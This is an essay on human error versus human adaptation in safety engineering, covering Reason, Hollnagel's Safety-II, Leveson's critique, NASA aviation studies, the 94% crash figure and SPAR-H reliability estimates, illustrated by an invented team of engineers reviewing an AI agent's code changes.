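# Human Error as a Hazard or a Resource in the Design of AI-Assisted Work

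## Two views of people in safety engineering

Safety engineering aims to prevent accidents in systems that can injure people or destroy things they value, such as aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and, increasingly, software that moves money or runs machinery. Nearly all of these systems include people, and engineers, psychologists and managers have long disagreed about what to assume about them. People forget steps, misread displays and skip rules. They also notice when an instrument is wrong, stop a procedure that is about to hurt someone, and keep badly designed equipment working. A designer who focuses on people's errors will add barriers, rules and automation, while one who focuses on how people prevent accidents will want to give them information and room to act. Anyone who assigns a person to check an AI system's work faces the same choice.

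The Second World War turned human error into a practical research problem. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of human error research, describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why the US Army's B-17 bombers so often crashed on landing. The controls for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and busy pilots were pulling up the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. Later cockpit researchers put "pilot errors" in quotation marks because so many of the errors came from the layout of the controls.

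The psychologist James Reason gave the two attitudes their best-known names, the person approach and the system approach. In *Human error* (2000), he described managers who take the person approach as tracing accidents to carelessness or forgetfulness and responding with posters, more procedures, retraining and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect errors even from good people and ask why the defences failed. This distinction is a forerunner of the later dispute over whether people are a hazard or a resource, but the two differ, because a designer can refuse to blame anybody and still regard people as the weakest part of the system. Reason also reported that organisations with unusually few accidents, on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, treat people's adjustments to changing events as one of their main safeguards.

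### One team, one bad change, four explanations

The following example is invented, with figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Five engineers review the changes that an AI agent writes for a live service that handles customers' payments and refunds. The agent writes 1,000 changes a week, 20 of which would do harm if they ran. Each engineer gets 200 changes a week, about four of them harmful. In a 40-hour week with no meetings or other work, each engineer has 12 minutes per change.

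A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. Harmful code running in the payment service is a hazard even when no customer triggers it. The loss occurs when someone's money goes missing.

*Human error* is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended or from what the situation required. People usually make that judgement afterwards, and OSHwiki, a workplace-safety encyclopedia from the European Union's safety agency, describes error as an attribution after the fact. Suppose an engineer approves a change after reading it for four minutes. People will call her approval an error if the change is one of the 20, but not if it is harmless.

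Now take a single harmful change, one that retries failed card payments and so charges some customers twice. An engineer might approve it for any of these reasons:

- **A slip.** She spots the double charge, means to click "reject" and hits "approve" beside it.
- **A mistake.** She reads the code carefully and believes that the card network discards duplicate charges. It doesn't.
- **A workaround.** The rules require a 40-minute payment test. With the queue growing she skips it, as she usually does for small changes, so that the work gets done.
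- **Malice.** She sees the double charge and lets it through because she wants to hurt the company.

In each case, the log shows a harmful change, an approval and a name. The cases differ only in her intention, but they need very different remedies. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that training cannot eliminate slips (or lapses, in which someone forgets a step), but that better design can make them rarer and less harmful. The brain research in *Errors and Action Monitoring* also supports building systems to survive errors, since it treats errors as part of the brain's normal functioning. Training does help with mistakes. HSE groups workarounds with shortcuts under "violations", adds that they are usually well-meant and often result from a badly designed task, and describes sabotage as rare. Reason's classification, as Read and colleagues describe it, also counts both routine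 rule-breaking and sabotage as violations. This grouping is awkward for a designer, because a faster test might end the workaround but would not stop a saboteur.

*Performance variability* is broader than error and covers all differences in how people do the same task, from person to person or day to day. In *From protection to resilience*, Erik Hollnagel (2008) attributes it to fatigue, limited attention, ingenuity, the wish to escape monotony, colleagues' expectations, changing demands and resources, and surroundings such as noise and heat. He argues that variability is an asset because nobody can write procedures for every situation, so people have to vary what they do.

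That conclusion does not hold for everything on the list. An engineer who reads a change to the refund code twice and skims a change to a help page is adapting to a difference in the work. An engineer who would block a piece of code on Tuesday morning but approve the identical code late on Friday, with nothing else changed, is being inconsistent. Hollnagel's argument about gaps in procedures supports the ingenuity on his list but not the tiredness, which does not help anyone fill a gap. In practice, adaptation and inconsistency can be hard to tell apart. Friday's engineer may be adapting to a queue of 60 changes and a manager who wants it empty, and adapting to such circumstances can make people's work worse.

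### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel later built a rival definition of safety around these adjustments. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. On this view, things go wrong because a component has failed, and people are the most variable component, so managers see them mainly as a liability. Managers find the failure, remove its cause or put up a barrier, and press staff to follow the procedure. Safety-II is the view that safety means as many things as possible going right. People are then a resource, because their adjustments make things go right when conditions vary. The white paper grew out of *resilience engineering*, the study and design of systems that keep working by adjusting to both expected and unexpected conditions.

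Safety departments spend nearly all their effort on failures, even when a task succeeds 9,999 times in 10,000. Hollnagel and colleagues, who argue for the newer view, think the successes need explaining too, and they reject the usual explanation that people followed the rules. They distinguish *work as imagined*, the task as rules and designers describe it, from *work as done*, the task as people carry it out. For example, a doctor who read and applied all fifty pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat any of them.

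The payment team would have such a gap too. Suppose the written procedure tells reviewers to read every line, run every test and compare the result with the original request. Twelve minutes isn't enough to do that for a large change, so the engineers glance at edits to help pages and log messages, and spend the time they save on code that touches money. This lets five people get through 1,000 changes, but it also lets a harmful line reach customers when the agent puts it in something that looks like a log message, even though the engineer has done nothing unusual. Hollnagel and colleagues claim that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, such as this one. If the claim holds, banning glancing would either make the queue grow or leave less attention for the refund code.

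*Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, describes one hospital case in which staff adjustments did harm and another in which an adjustment helped. In the first, the hospital's protocol called for two cancer drugs to arrive in separate packages on separate days. Someone put them in one package because the 18-year-old patient tended to miss appointments. A registrar three days into the post agreed to supervise the injections, which was outside his duties, because nobody else seemed to be free. The junior doctor injected both drugs into the spine, though one was meant for a vein, and the patient died about three weeks later. In the second case, a nurse counting swabs during heart surgery on a baby found one missing, and the surgeon ignored her. After ten minutes she said she would hand over no more instruments. The surgeon then had to look,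 and found the swab pressing on a coronary artery.

In both cases people stepped outside the expected routine for the patient's sake. Two stories can't show how often such steps help and how often they kill. But enthusiasts for adaptation might overlook that a standard procedure, the swab count, justified the nurse's improvised refusal in the second case.

Hollnagel and colleagues themselves propose combining the two views. They write that most adverse events are simple enough for the old methods, and that managers should keep investigating failures and stay alert to the possibility of failure while also studying frequent, ordinary work. They are not wholly consistent about this, since they also write that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". That stronger claim doesn't follow from their argument, because even if every outcome depends on variability, removing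 one particular variation may still prevent one particular accident.

According to Hollnagel, how far a workplace needs the newer view depends on how *tractable* it is. He calls a system tractable when people know the principles on which it works, can describe it fairly quickly and without too much detail, and it doesn't change in the meantime. The white paper places aviation and manufacturing towards the tractable end and much of health care at the other. The payment service falls somewhere between. It goes through 1,000 changes a week, faster than anyone can describe it. But its code is all written down, engineers can test it before it runs, and they can usually leave a doubtful change until Monday, whereas doctors can't delay treating a patient with chest pain.

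### Leveson's objections

The most persistent critic of this scheme is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She had earlier worked with Hollnagel, editing the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* with him and David Woods. She made her critique in *Safety III* (2020) and directed it at health care in a later version, *Safety-III*.

No industry has ever run on Safety-I, she argues. Hospitals, for example, sterilise instruments to prevent outbreaks, not just in response to them. The established practice is *system safety engineering*, in which engineers identify hazards in advance and design the whole system, including its people, to prevent or control them. These engineers also don't see people chiefly as a liability. They keep pilots in cockpits because pilots can deal with what the designers missed, and the US aviation regulator is resisting single-pilot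 airliners for safety reasons.

Defenders of Safety-II can concede that Safety-I misrepresents engineers and still argue that it describes managers. Hollnagel and colleagues find the Safety-I view dominant among policymakers, managers and regulators, who are removed from the work, and say that clinicians already mix the two views. Reason called the person approach the dominant tradition in medicine and elsewhere. Read and colleagues find that it persists in road safety, where people cite a US agency's figure attributing 94% of crashes to the driver as proof that human error causes them. Leveson herself grants that operators make convenient scapegoats and that standard safety engineering explains accidents as chains of failures, which is much the same causal model that the white paper attributes to Safety-I. Safety-I is therefore close to a caricature of the history of engineering, but it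 is easy to recognise in what many organisations do in the week after an accident.

Her complaint about vagueness is stronger. An enormous number of things can "go right" in a hospital, and many have little to do with safety. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning its surroundings. The payment team's reviews show why this matters to a designer. If the engineers approve everything, 980 decisions out of 1,000 are right. If they review carefully, stopping 15 of the 20 harmful changes but wrongly blocking 30 harmless ones, only 965 are right. Judged by the number of right decisions, the team should stop reviewing. Counting wrong decisions leads to the same bad conclusion, because they rise from 20 to 35, so both of Hollnagel's definitions are at fault. Leveson's approach avoids this problem. She has the people with a stake in the system name the losses they will not accept,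 then works back to the hazards. By that measure, careful review is better because it cuts the harmful changes in the live service from 20 to five.

Hollnagel and colleagues have a partial reply, because they define success by outcomes that are "intended and acceptable", and double charges are not acceptable. But their definition provides no way to weigh 30 delayed improvements against 15 harmful changes stopped. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, finds that the literature on these approaches gives risk only limited attention, and argues that people need the concept of risk to judge which approach suits them.

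Leveson argues that variability matters for safety only when behaviour crosses a safe boundary. Engineers should let people vary what they do inside the boundary and design the system to stay safe when someone crosses it. Sometimes they should remove a variation entirely. For example, hospitals can use incompatible connectors for different kinds of tubing so that no one can attach a feeding tube to a drug line. It is hard to think of a useful adaptation that this prevents, and here her position is more convincing than the white paper's blanket statement about constraints.

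Still, her rule depends on somebody knowing where the boundary is, which she herself doubts. She cites the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who held that people under pressure for efficiency drift towards the edge of safe behaviour and often find it only by crossing it. She infers that success teaches little, because a hundred uneventful shortcuts merely persuade people that the shortcut is safe. A defender of Safety-II can reply that this drift is visible in ordinary work. Someone who watches routine reviews can notice, months before a customer is harmed, that the engineers have stopped running the payment test. Hazard analysis is then needed to judge whether the missing test matters.

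Leveson most sharply criticizes Hollnagel's claim that things go right and wrong in the same way. She calls it hard to understand and complains that his books offer almost no examples. She fairly objects that when a car stops in time, the driver pressed the brake, but when it hits something, the driver may not have. Yet one of her own cases fits Hollnagel's description well. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, and nobody had told her. She acted just as she had when things went well, but the situation had changed. Some accidents involve people acting differently from when things go right, and others involve people acting the same way in a changed situation, which is roughly what the white paper's proposal to combine the views implies.

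Leveson calls her own alternative Safety-III, a label she says she uses only for convenience. It keeps the aims of system safety engineering but replaces the chain of failures with systems theory, in which safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact and on the feedback between them. Accidents happen when the controls over a hazard are inadequate. Although her argument is polemical, she is sympathetic to people. She writes that they usually vary their performance for very good reasons, and that designers must give them what they need to recover from trouble: a sign that something is wrong, accurate information in time, and the means to act.

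The two camps would agree on much of what to do in the payment team. Both would keep the engineers, and neither would start by disciplining the one who approved the double charge, because they would want to know how she really reviews changes. They would use the team's spare time differently. Leveson would have the team use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to work out how harmful code could reach customers, while Hollnagel would have someone sit beside the engineers on an uneventful day. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020), a blog post that compares Leveson with the resilience engineers, concludes that relying on human adaptation is both dangerous and inevitable, and that designers should therefore reduce the need for it and also prepare people to do it well. That seems right, at least for the moderate versions of each view.

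Disagreement remains about how well engineers can predict what a complex system will do. Leveson is the more confident that they can. Ale, Hartford and Slater argue in *Variability* (2019) that AI counts against such confidence, because a system that adjusts itself to its surroundings is less predictable than a fixed one, and that Safety-II seems to suit it better. But they also warn that believing in people's ability to cope tempts engineers to stop analysing what could go wrong. Before the Tenerife air disaster of 1977, aircraft had been diverted to a small airfield and were taking off in poor visibility, with air traffic controllers whose English was limited. People in aviation regarded each of these as routine coping, but together they led to the crash. HSE similarly advises people who assess risks not to assume that an operator will always be present, notice the problem and act at once.

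### What "error as a resource" can mean

People who call error a resource may mean any of three things, and a designer would act on each of them differently.

One meaning is that error and useful adaptation have the same source, though the error itself has no value. The payment team benefits from being free to decide where to look, and that freedom means it will occasionally miss a harmful line, like the one it let through. A designer who accepts this will protect the freedom where it is useful and look for ways to make misses less harmful, for instance by making every change easy to undo.

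Errors are also a resource because they provide information about the system. Reason calls near misses "free lessons", without which people discover the limits of safe operation only by having an accident. Leveson similarly argues that when several people make the same error with a procedure, the designers' assumptions about how people behave were probably wrong. If three of the five engineers have at some time hit "approve" when they meant "reject", the team should move the buttons. But others can learn from errors only if people report them. Leveson describes industries that rewarded the groups with the fewest incidents and then saw reports fall and serious accidents rise.

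An investigator can also learn little from an error without knowing what happens on ordinary days. Ale and colleagues call this the denominator problem. Suppose engineers only skimmed three of the four harmful changes that got through last month, but they also skim three-quarters of the changes that cause no trouble. Those four cases then give no reason to single out skimming, and a rule against it might take many hours and prevent nothing. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the Safety-II habit of studying normal work, although Ale and colleagues are otherwise wary of Safety-II.

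The last meaning is practice. *Human error*, a psychology text also titled with that phrase, observes that people build skill through feedback from their errors. Reviewing tends to lack that feedback. An engineer who approves the double charge and hears about it the next morning may never miss that pattern again, but if the accounts department finds the fault two months later and repairs it without telling her, she learns nothing. Practising on live payments is also expensive. A copy of the service with no real money in it would work better, provided someone tells the engineers what they missed.

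## Studying how the work is really done

Before a company gives any part of a job to an AI system, it needs to know what people do in that job now, including the problems they prevent. Suppose the payment company wants a second AI system to approve the 400 changes a week that touch only help pages and log messages. At the team's average of 12 minutes per change, a manager might expect to save 80 hours and move two engineers to other work. But the engineers only glance at those changes, for about three minutes each, so the company would save only 20 hours. With two engineers gone, the other 600 changes, which include all the code that handles money, would get 12 minutes each instead of 18. The manager would probably have caught the mistake by watching one of the engineers work for an hour.

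In 2016 Uber, which was planning air taxis, observed that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody can estimate how safe an automated aircraft will be without knowing what pilots now do to keep flights safe. Airlines and regulators collect a great deal of data on failures but very little on how pilots keep flights safe, so the team tried several ways to get it.

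### Interviews, observation and records

The simplest method is to ask people. The NASA team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe a specific unexpected event from routine work. (Earlier researchers had described a disturbance to a group and asked how they would handle it, which is more likely to produce the textbook answer.) The pilots talked about slowing down for the aircraft ahead, listening for stress in a colleague's voice and deciding early what would make them divert. Some had struck a bird and announced it on the shared radio frequency, which added to their work and didn't help their own flight but warned the aircraft behind. An automated aircraft designed only to complete its own flight safely would not send that warning unless a designer had learned that pilots do.

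The team also interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. Eleven said that they showed resilient performance at least once a day, and nine said that at least once a week they made decisions the procedures do not specify. The first figure is weak evidence, because the NASA researchers had opened the session with a presentation on resilience engineering, which would make most people reluctant to say they lacked resilience. NASA researchers who later surveyed pilots about normal flights said the method's problems included leading questions and the wish to give a desirable answer, and wondered whether some pilots were repeating ideas from their training. Interviewees also leave out whatever seems too ordinary to mention. The controllers said that adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do", and none had described it in the incident reports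 they filed. An interviewer will therefore learn more by asking what happened on a particular recent day than by asking for examples of good work.

Observers can catch some of what people don't think to say. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. For a 2013 report, a working group of industry experts and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, drew on audits of 9,155 flights. The group found that crews completed only one flight in ten as they had planned it and entered it in the flight computer. Accident files could not have supplied that figure. But the audit forms are built around threats and errors, and observers record what the crew did well only as free text. If a pilot slows down so early that no threat develops, the observer has nothing to code. British and Irish air traffic services have tried a survey that records controllers' good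 habits directly, though it covers only five areas, such as how they scan their displays.

People may also behave differently when someone is watching. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend describes surgical trainees whose AI-based training system recorded their mistakes. The trainees were afraid of making mistakes, performed unnaturally and learned less. The payment engineers might well start reading every log message in full if they thought the observer reported to their manager.

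Automatic records avoid some of this, and they cover far more work than an observer can. Holbrook and colleagues took flight-recorder data from 1,000 flights, half of which had been flying too fast when they descended through 1,000 feet. They trained an algorithm to recognise the conditions that tend to precede this, then searched the other 500 flights for moments when the estimated risk rose and fell again. In one, the crew had selected an unusually high speed and then lowered it, and in another, the aircraft was descending too steeply until the pilot slowed the descent. The pilots seem to have corrected these problems before anyone would have noticed them. The algorithm could also have overestimated the risk on flights that were going to slow down in time, and flight recorders don't capture what pilots were thinking.

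The team's study at Barcelona airport had the same limit. Before take-off, pilots must move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range, but they choose when. Of 980 departing crews, 49% did this check at one turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway, and none did it before starting to taxi. The researchers think the pilots chose a moment of low workload. That is plausible, but habit or an airline's own guidance could also explain the timing, and the team recommended asking the pilots.

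Written incident reports include people's reasons, but people file them because something went wrong. NASA's reporting system for aviation has 14 categories for the type of anomaly and only four for what a controller did about it. The NASA project *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025) proposed using the language model Llama 3.1 to find examples of resilient behaviour in more than 250,000 of these reports. This would make reading them much less work, but the archive would still leave out days when nothing went wrong. The FAA working group also warned that how often people report an event does not show how often it happens.

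Holbrook and colleagues organised their findings using Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid, a set of questions about four abilities. The right-hand column below adapts the grid to the payment team.

| Ability | What pilots reported | What to ask an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Expecting that a published arrival route will not work today | Which changes do you expect trouble from before you open them? |
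| Monitor | Listening to other crews on the shared frequency | What do you keep an eye on besides the code? |
| Respond | Putting off a decision until they know more | What do you do when you are unsure and the queue is long? |
| Learn | Teaching colleagues, using rules of thumb | What do you know about this service that nobody has written down? |

The grid helps interviewers ask about more than emergencies, but it doesn't show how often people do these things or whether doing them is wise. NASA's list of strategies includes deviating from a procedure after assessing the risk, and an engineer who skips the 40-minute payment test because the change looks small could describe her decision that way. The methods are also new. MITRE's *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability with Safety II* (2024), written to help the FAA apply these ideas, found plenty of theory in the literature but few practical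 applications that had brought immediate benefits.

### Why only one flight in eight follows the published route

Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the gap between work as imagined and work as done with the arrival routes that airports publish, which set out the path, heights and speeds for an aircraft's descent. An analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports found that only 12.4% fully complied with the path and heights, even with a margin of a mile to either side and 300 feet up or down.

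Stewart and Matthews point out in *Objective Assessment Method for RNAV STAR Adherence*, an earlier NASA study of 24 airports, that controllers can keep other aircraft away from one on its published route because they know its path. An aircraft that leaves its route could come too close to another and, at worst, collide with it.

The figure could also mean that the routes are too rigid and that people keep traffic flowing despite them. Stewart and Matthews found that at some points aircraft missed the prescribed height by round multiples of 1,000 feet, which suggests that controllers had given them a different height. A pilot who obeys such an instruction is doing the job properly, yet the flight counts as non-compliant. Radar tracks alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include what the controller said. But in *Variables Influencing RNAV STAR Adherence*, the study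 NASA cites for the 12.4%, Stewart, Matthews and colleagues linked missed heights to steep paths and merging routes, and sideways deviations to merging traffic and the rate of arrivals. They concluded that some procedures are not flexible enough for normal operations.

The evidence favours this second explanation of why flights leave the route, but it doesn't show that leaving is harmless. A controller can have a good reason for moving an aircraft and still leave it with less room. The 12.4% therefore doesn't measure how often people make errors or adapt cleverly. A designer can still learn from it that software built only to fly the published arrival would do what one flight in eight does now.

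Sometimes the remedy is to correct the plan. *Improving Efficiency Through the Publication of Expected Distances for Standard Terminal Arrival* describes European airports where aircraft often take shortcuts. Airlines plan for the full published route, so they load fuel they don't need. Some airports have begun to publish the distance crews can expect to fly.

### Counting the accidents that people prevent

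Arguments for removing people usually cite human error's share of accidents, which for aviation is commonly put at 70% to 80%. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019), a talk on the NASA work, uses a thought experiment to show that this share leaves out the malfunctions crews deal with on normal flights. Jet airliners made 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. The cockpit audits suggest that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or about 48.8 million flights over the same period.

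| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| **People played a part** | 310 (an error contributed) | 48,799,922 (the crew managed a malfunction) |
| **No such part** | 78 | 195,199,690 |

Dividing 48.8 million interventions by 310 accidents involving error gives about 157,000 interventions per accident. Accident statistics cover only the left-hand column, so they leave out the interventions.

The calculation is a useful corrective, but people have overstated what it shows. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the US pilots' union magazine, the NASA team wrote that pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" 157,000 times for each such accident. But according to the FAA working group, the 20% is the share of flights on which observers noted a malfunction as a threat, not the share on which pilots kept the flight safe. The group adds that most malfunctions do not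 lead to accidents or incidents. Many of the 48.8 million flights would presumably have landed safely if the crew had done nothing about the malfunction.

Pilots prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to if more than 310 of the flights with malfunctions, or one in 157,000, would otherwise have crashed. It would be surprising if the true rate were not higher than that, but nobody has counted. Butler, in *Embry-Riddle President Puts Forward New Approach to Resilient Performance in Aviation Safety*, quotes Holbrook as saying that pilot intervention has "kept millions of flights safe". If that means pilots averted millions of accidents, the rate would have to be much higher. Even two million would require that one malfunction in 24 would otherwise have led to a crash.

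The sum is also incomplete in the other direction, because it includes only malfunctions, not the storms, controllers' mistakes and blocked runways that crews also handle.

For a designer, the larger difficulty is that the ratio of 157,000 to one compares pilots with nobody, when the real alternative is a particular machine that would handle some malfunctions and cause some accidents of its own. Pilots deal with most malfunctions by following a checklist, and software might do that well. The FAA working group also describes rare cases in which no checklist existed or several failures overlapped, and the crew had to rely on knowledge and experience. Some interviewees feared that such failures were becoming more common as aircraft systems grew more interconnected. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra,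 2023) examined 20 incident reports and five accidents, and noted that pilots find it hard to decide when to stop diagnosing a fault and start planning to divert. A count of malfunctions that separated the checklist cases from the others would be far more useful to a designer than the ratio.

### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Road safety has its own figure for the accident share. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a short report by the US road safety agency, covers 5,470 crashes that investigators examined between 2005 and 2007. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the surroundings in 2%, with 2% unknown. The report states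 that the critical reason is not meant as the cause of the crash or a finding of fault.

The result depends heavily on choosing one critical reason per crash. If a driver takes an icy bend too fast, the investigator can record the ice as an associated factor, but if the critical reason is the speed, the crash counts toward the 94% attributed to drivers. The investigators also judged vehicles mainly by looking at the outside, so they would have missed many internal faults. A resident of Maine still cited the figures to the state's legislature as part of an argument that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer.

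Similarly high figures were published before the 2015 report, and Stanford CIS (2013) traced several of them. One British study from 1980 attributed 95% of crashes mainly to error or impairment by drivers or pedestrians. In an American study from 2001, drivers' behaviour "caused or contributed to" 99% of crashes. The studies measured different things, but their figures are similar enough that people quote them as if they agreed.

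The 94% figure then became an argument for automation. Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) recounts that the US transportation secretary cited it on television in January 2018. Vice's *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* quotes NHTSA's web page on automated vehicles, which attributed their potential to save lives to the "fact" that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal board that investigates transport accidents, complained that companies were using the figure to claim their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure in January 2022, days after she criticised it in public, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

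Holbrook's table shows the same gap here. A survey that starts from crashes leaves out the times a driver avoided one by braking for a child or steering around a lorry that had drifted out of its lane. Without counting those times, nobody can tell how many crashes an automated car would prevent and how many it would add. The share of losses attributed to human error can also be uninformative. An engineer must approve every change on the payment team, so an engineer has approved every harmful change that reaches a customer. Human error would therefore "account for" 100% of the losses even if the engineers stopped 19 of the 20 harmful changes each week.

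The survey still supports helping drivers at particular moments, which is a much more modest proposal than replacing them. Investigators classed 41% of the drivers' critical reasons as failures of recognition, such as inattention or distraction. A device that warned the driver or applied the brakes might have prevented some of those crashes, whatever else led up to them.

### The work that makes an AI tool usable

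Some of the work a designer needs to find exists only because of an earlier AI tool. The best-known account is *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins's field study of Sepsis Watch. Duke University Hospital introduced this system in 2018 to estimate which emergency patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the doctors. To make this work, they had to learn when to interrupt a busy doctor, look through the patient's records so they could offer more than a score, and find a tactful way to question a doctor's judgement. Elish and Watkins call this repair work. A hospital that copied the software without giving nurses time for this work would not get the same results.

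Easy work can also have a hidden use. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its simplest calls to save effort. Staff became more stressed and anxious because those calls had been their only rest between difficult ones. This is only one briefly described case, but the payment company should consider it before removing the help pages.

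Staff who quietly make up for a tool's faults also hide them. The NASA researchers who surveyed pilots noted that people's adaptability can allow bad designs and procedures to persist. Suppose the payment engineers rewrite a hundred vague requests each week before passing them to the AI agent, and nobody records it. The company measures 20 harmful changes in 1,000 and treats that as the agent's error rate. If it then lets the sales staff send requests straight to the agent, the rate may rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

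## Analysing how people could contribute to harm

Once the payment company knows how its engineers actually work, it can look for ways a new arrangement might fail before customers discover them. Safety engineers have two methods for this. In human reliability analysis, an analyst estimates how likely a person is to fail at a particular task. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson would have the team use, the analyst mostly leaves out probabilities and asks what could lead a sensible person to do something unsafe.

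### Estimating how many harmful changes reviewers will miss

SPAR-H is a widely used form of human reliability analysis. Idaho National Laboratory developed it for the US nuclear regulator in the 1990s as a quicker alternative to THERP, a method from a 1983 handbook that took considerable training to use. The analyst starts with a nominal error probability, which is 0.01 for a "diagnosis" and 0.001 for an "action". Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that diagnosis covers all the thinking in a task, even deciding to act. Reading a change and judging whether it would do harm is therefore a diagnosis, and clicking "reject" is an action. Most tasks involve both, but the example leaves out the click because it adds so little to the error probability.

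The analyst then rates eight conditions. Each rating has a multiplier, and the table shows plausible ratings for the payment team.

| Condition | Multipliers for diagnosis | Payment team |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | Barely adequate: 10 |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | Nominal: 1 |
| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | Moderate: 2 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | Nominal: 1 |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | Nominal: 1 |
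| Display and controls | 0.5 to 50 | Nominal: 1 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | Nominal: 1 |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | Poor: 2 |

The engineers have about 18 minutes for each substantial change. If a careful check takes that long, their time is "barely adequate", which means they have exactly as long as the task requires. Work processes are poor because the manager praises people for clearing the queue and nobody tells them what they missed. The queue might also make the engineers anxious, but Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count one influence twice, so stress stays at nominal.

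Multiplying the ratings gives a combined factor of 40. Plain multiplication would then give an error probability of 0.01 × 40, or 40%. With worse ratings it could give a probability above one, which is impossible, so the SPAR-H manual has analysts apply a correction when three or more conditions are adverse:

corrected probability = (0.01 × 40) / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error rather than its probability. The nominal odds are one miss to 99 catches. Multiplying them by 40 gives 40 misses to 99 catches, or 40 misses in every 139 harmful changes.

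The estimate is therefore that the engineers will miss about 29% of the harmful changes, or roughly six of the 20 each week. (The company would need a separate estimate for harmless changes that they wrongly block.)

The result is very sensitive to the ratings. If the analyst decides that the engineers have slightly more time than they need, the rating for time becomes nominal, the combined factor falls to four, and the estimate drops to 4%, less than one harmful change a week. If a careful check takes 20 minutes and the engineers have 18, time is "inadequate" and the analyst must set the probability to 1, as if the engineers would miss every fault. That can't be right for code review, since someone who reads nine-tenths of a change will still catch many faults. The rule makes more sense for a reactor crew that must act before a deadline.

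### Allowing for dependence between reviewers

If two engineers each miss 29% of harmful changes, they will both miss about 8% (29% of 29%) only if one missing a change doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. SPAR-H analysts adjust for this dependence using five levels taken from THERP. They consider, for instance, whether the same people do both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time, and whether any new information appears in between. At high dependence, the second person's chance of failing is halfway between the original estimate and 100%.

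| Dependence | Chance the second engineer misses what the first missed | Harmful changes both miss, per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 1.7 |
| Low | 32% | 1.9 |
| Moderate | 39% | 2.2 |
| High | 64% | 3.7 |
| Complete | 100% | 5.8 |

Two engineers who read the same misleading summary by the AI agent are probably near the bottom of this table. The table also doesn't account for the time the second engineer spends. If the same five people review everything twice, they have half as long for each review, and the starting figure of 29% no longer applies.

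The same caution applies when an AI system does one of the checks. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues for judging a person and an AI system by their joint reliability. In an illustration from the paper, a person who gets 80% right works with an AI that gets 60% right, and together they fail only 8% of the time. That figure is 20% multiplied by 40%, so it assumes that their errors are independent. At THERP's high level of dependence, the joint failure rate would be 14%, and adding the AI would reduce the failure rate by six percentage points instead of 12. The paper makes weakly correlated errors a condition of its argument, but a designer would have to check that condition for each pairing.

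### Where the probabilities come from

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the sources of the figures in the payment example. The nominal error probability of 0.01 is THERP's figure for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The multiplier of ten for barely adequate time comes from THERP's estimate for a crew with only 20 minutes. Moderate complexity doubles the error probability because THERP gives twice the error probability for responding to four simultaneous alarms as for three. The multiplier for poor work processes comes from another reliability method, HEART, and the SPAR-H developers' judgement.

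SPAR-H's developers also relied on judgement to extrapolate figures for conditions that improve performance, because THERP had none. Boring and Blackman write that the method "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates" (HEP is human error probability). They also repeat the manual's warning that the effects of real conditions may not multiply together or be independent. In one laboratory experiment, the effect of a complex task depended on how much time and experience people had, and people made more errors than SPAR-H predicted. The question of how to combine conditions also arises for newer methods. The regulator paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how one of these, IDHEAS-ECA, combines them.

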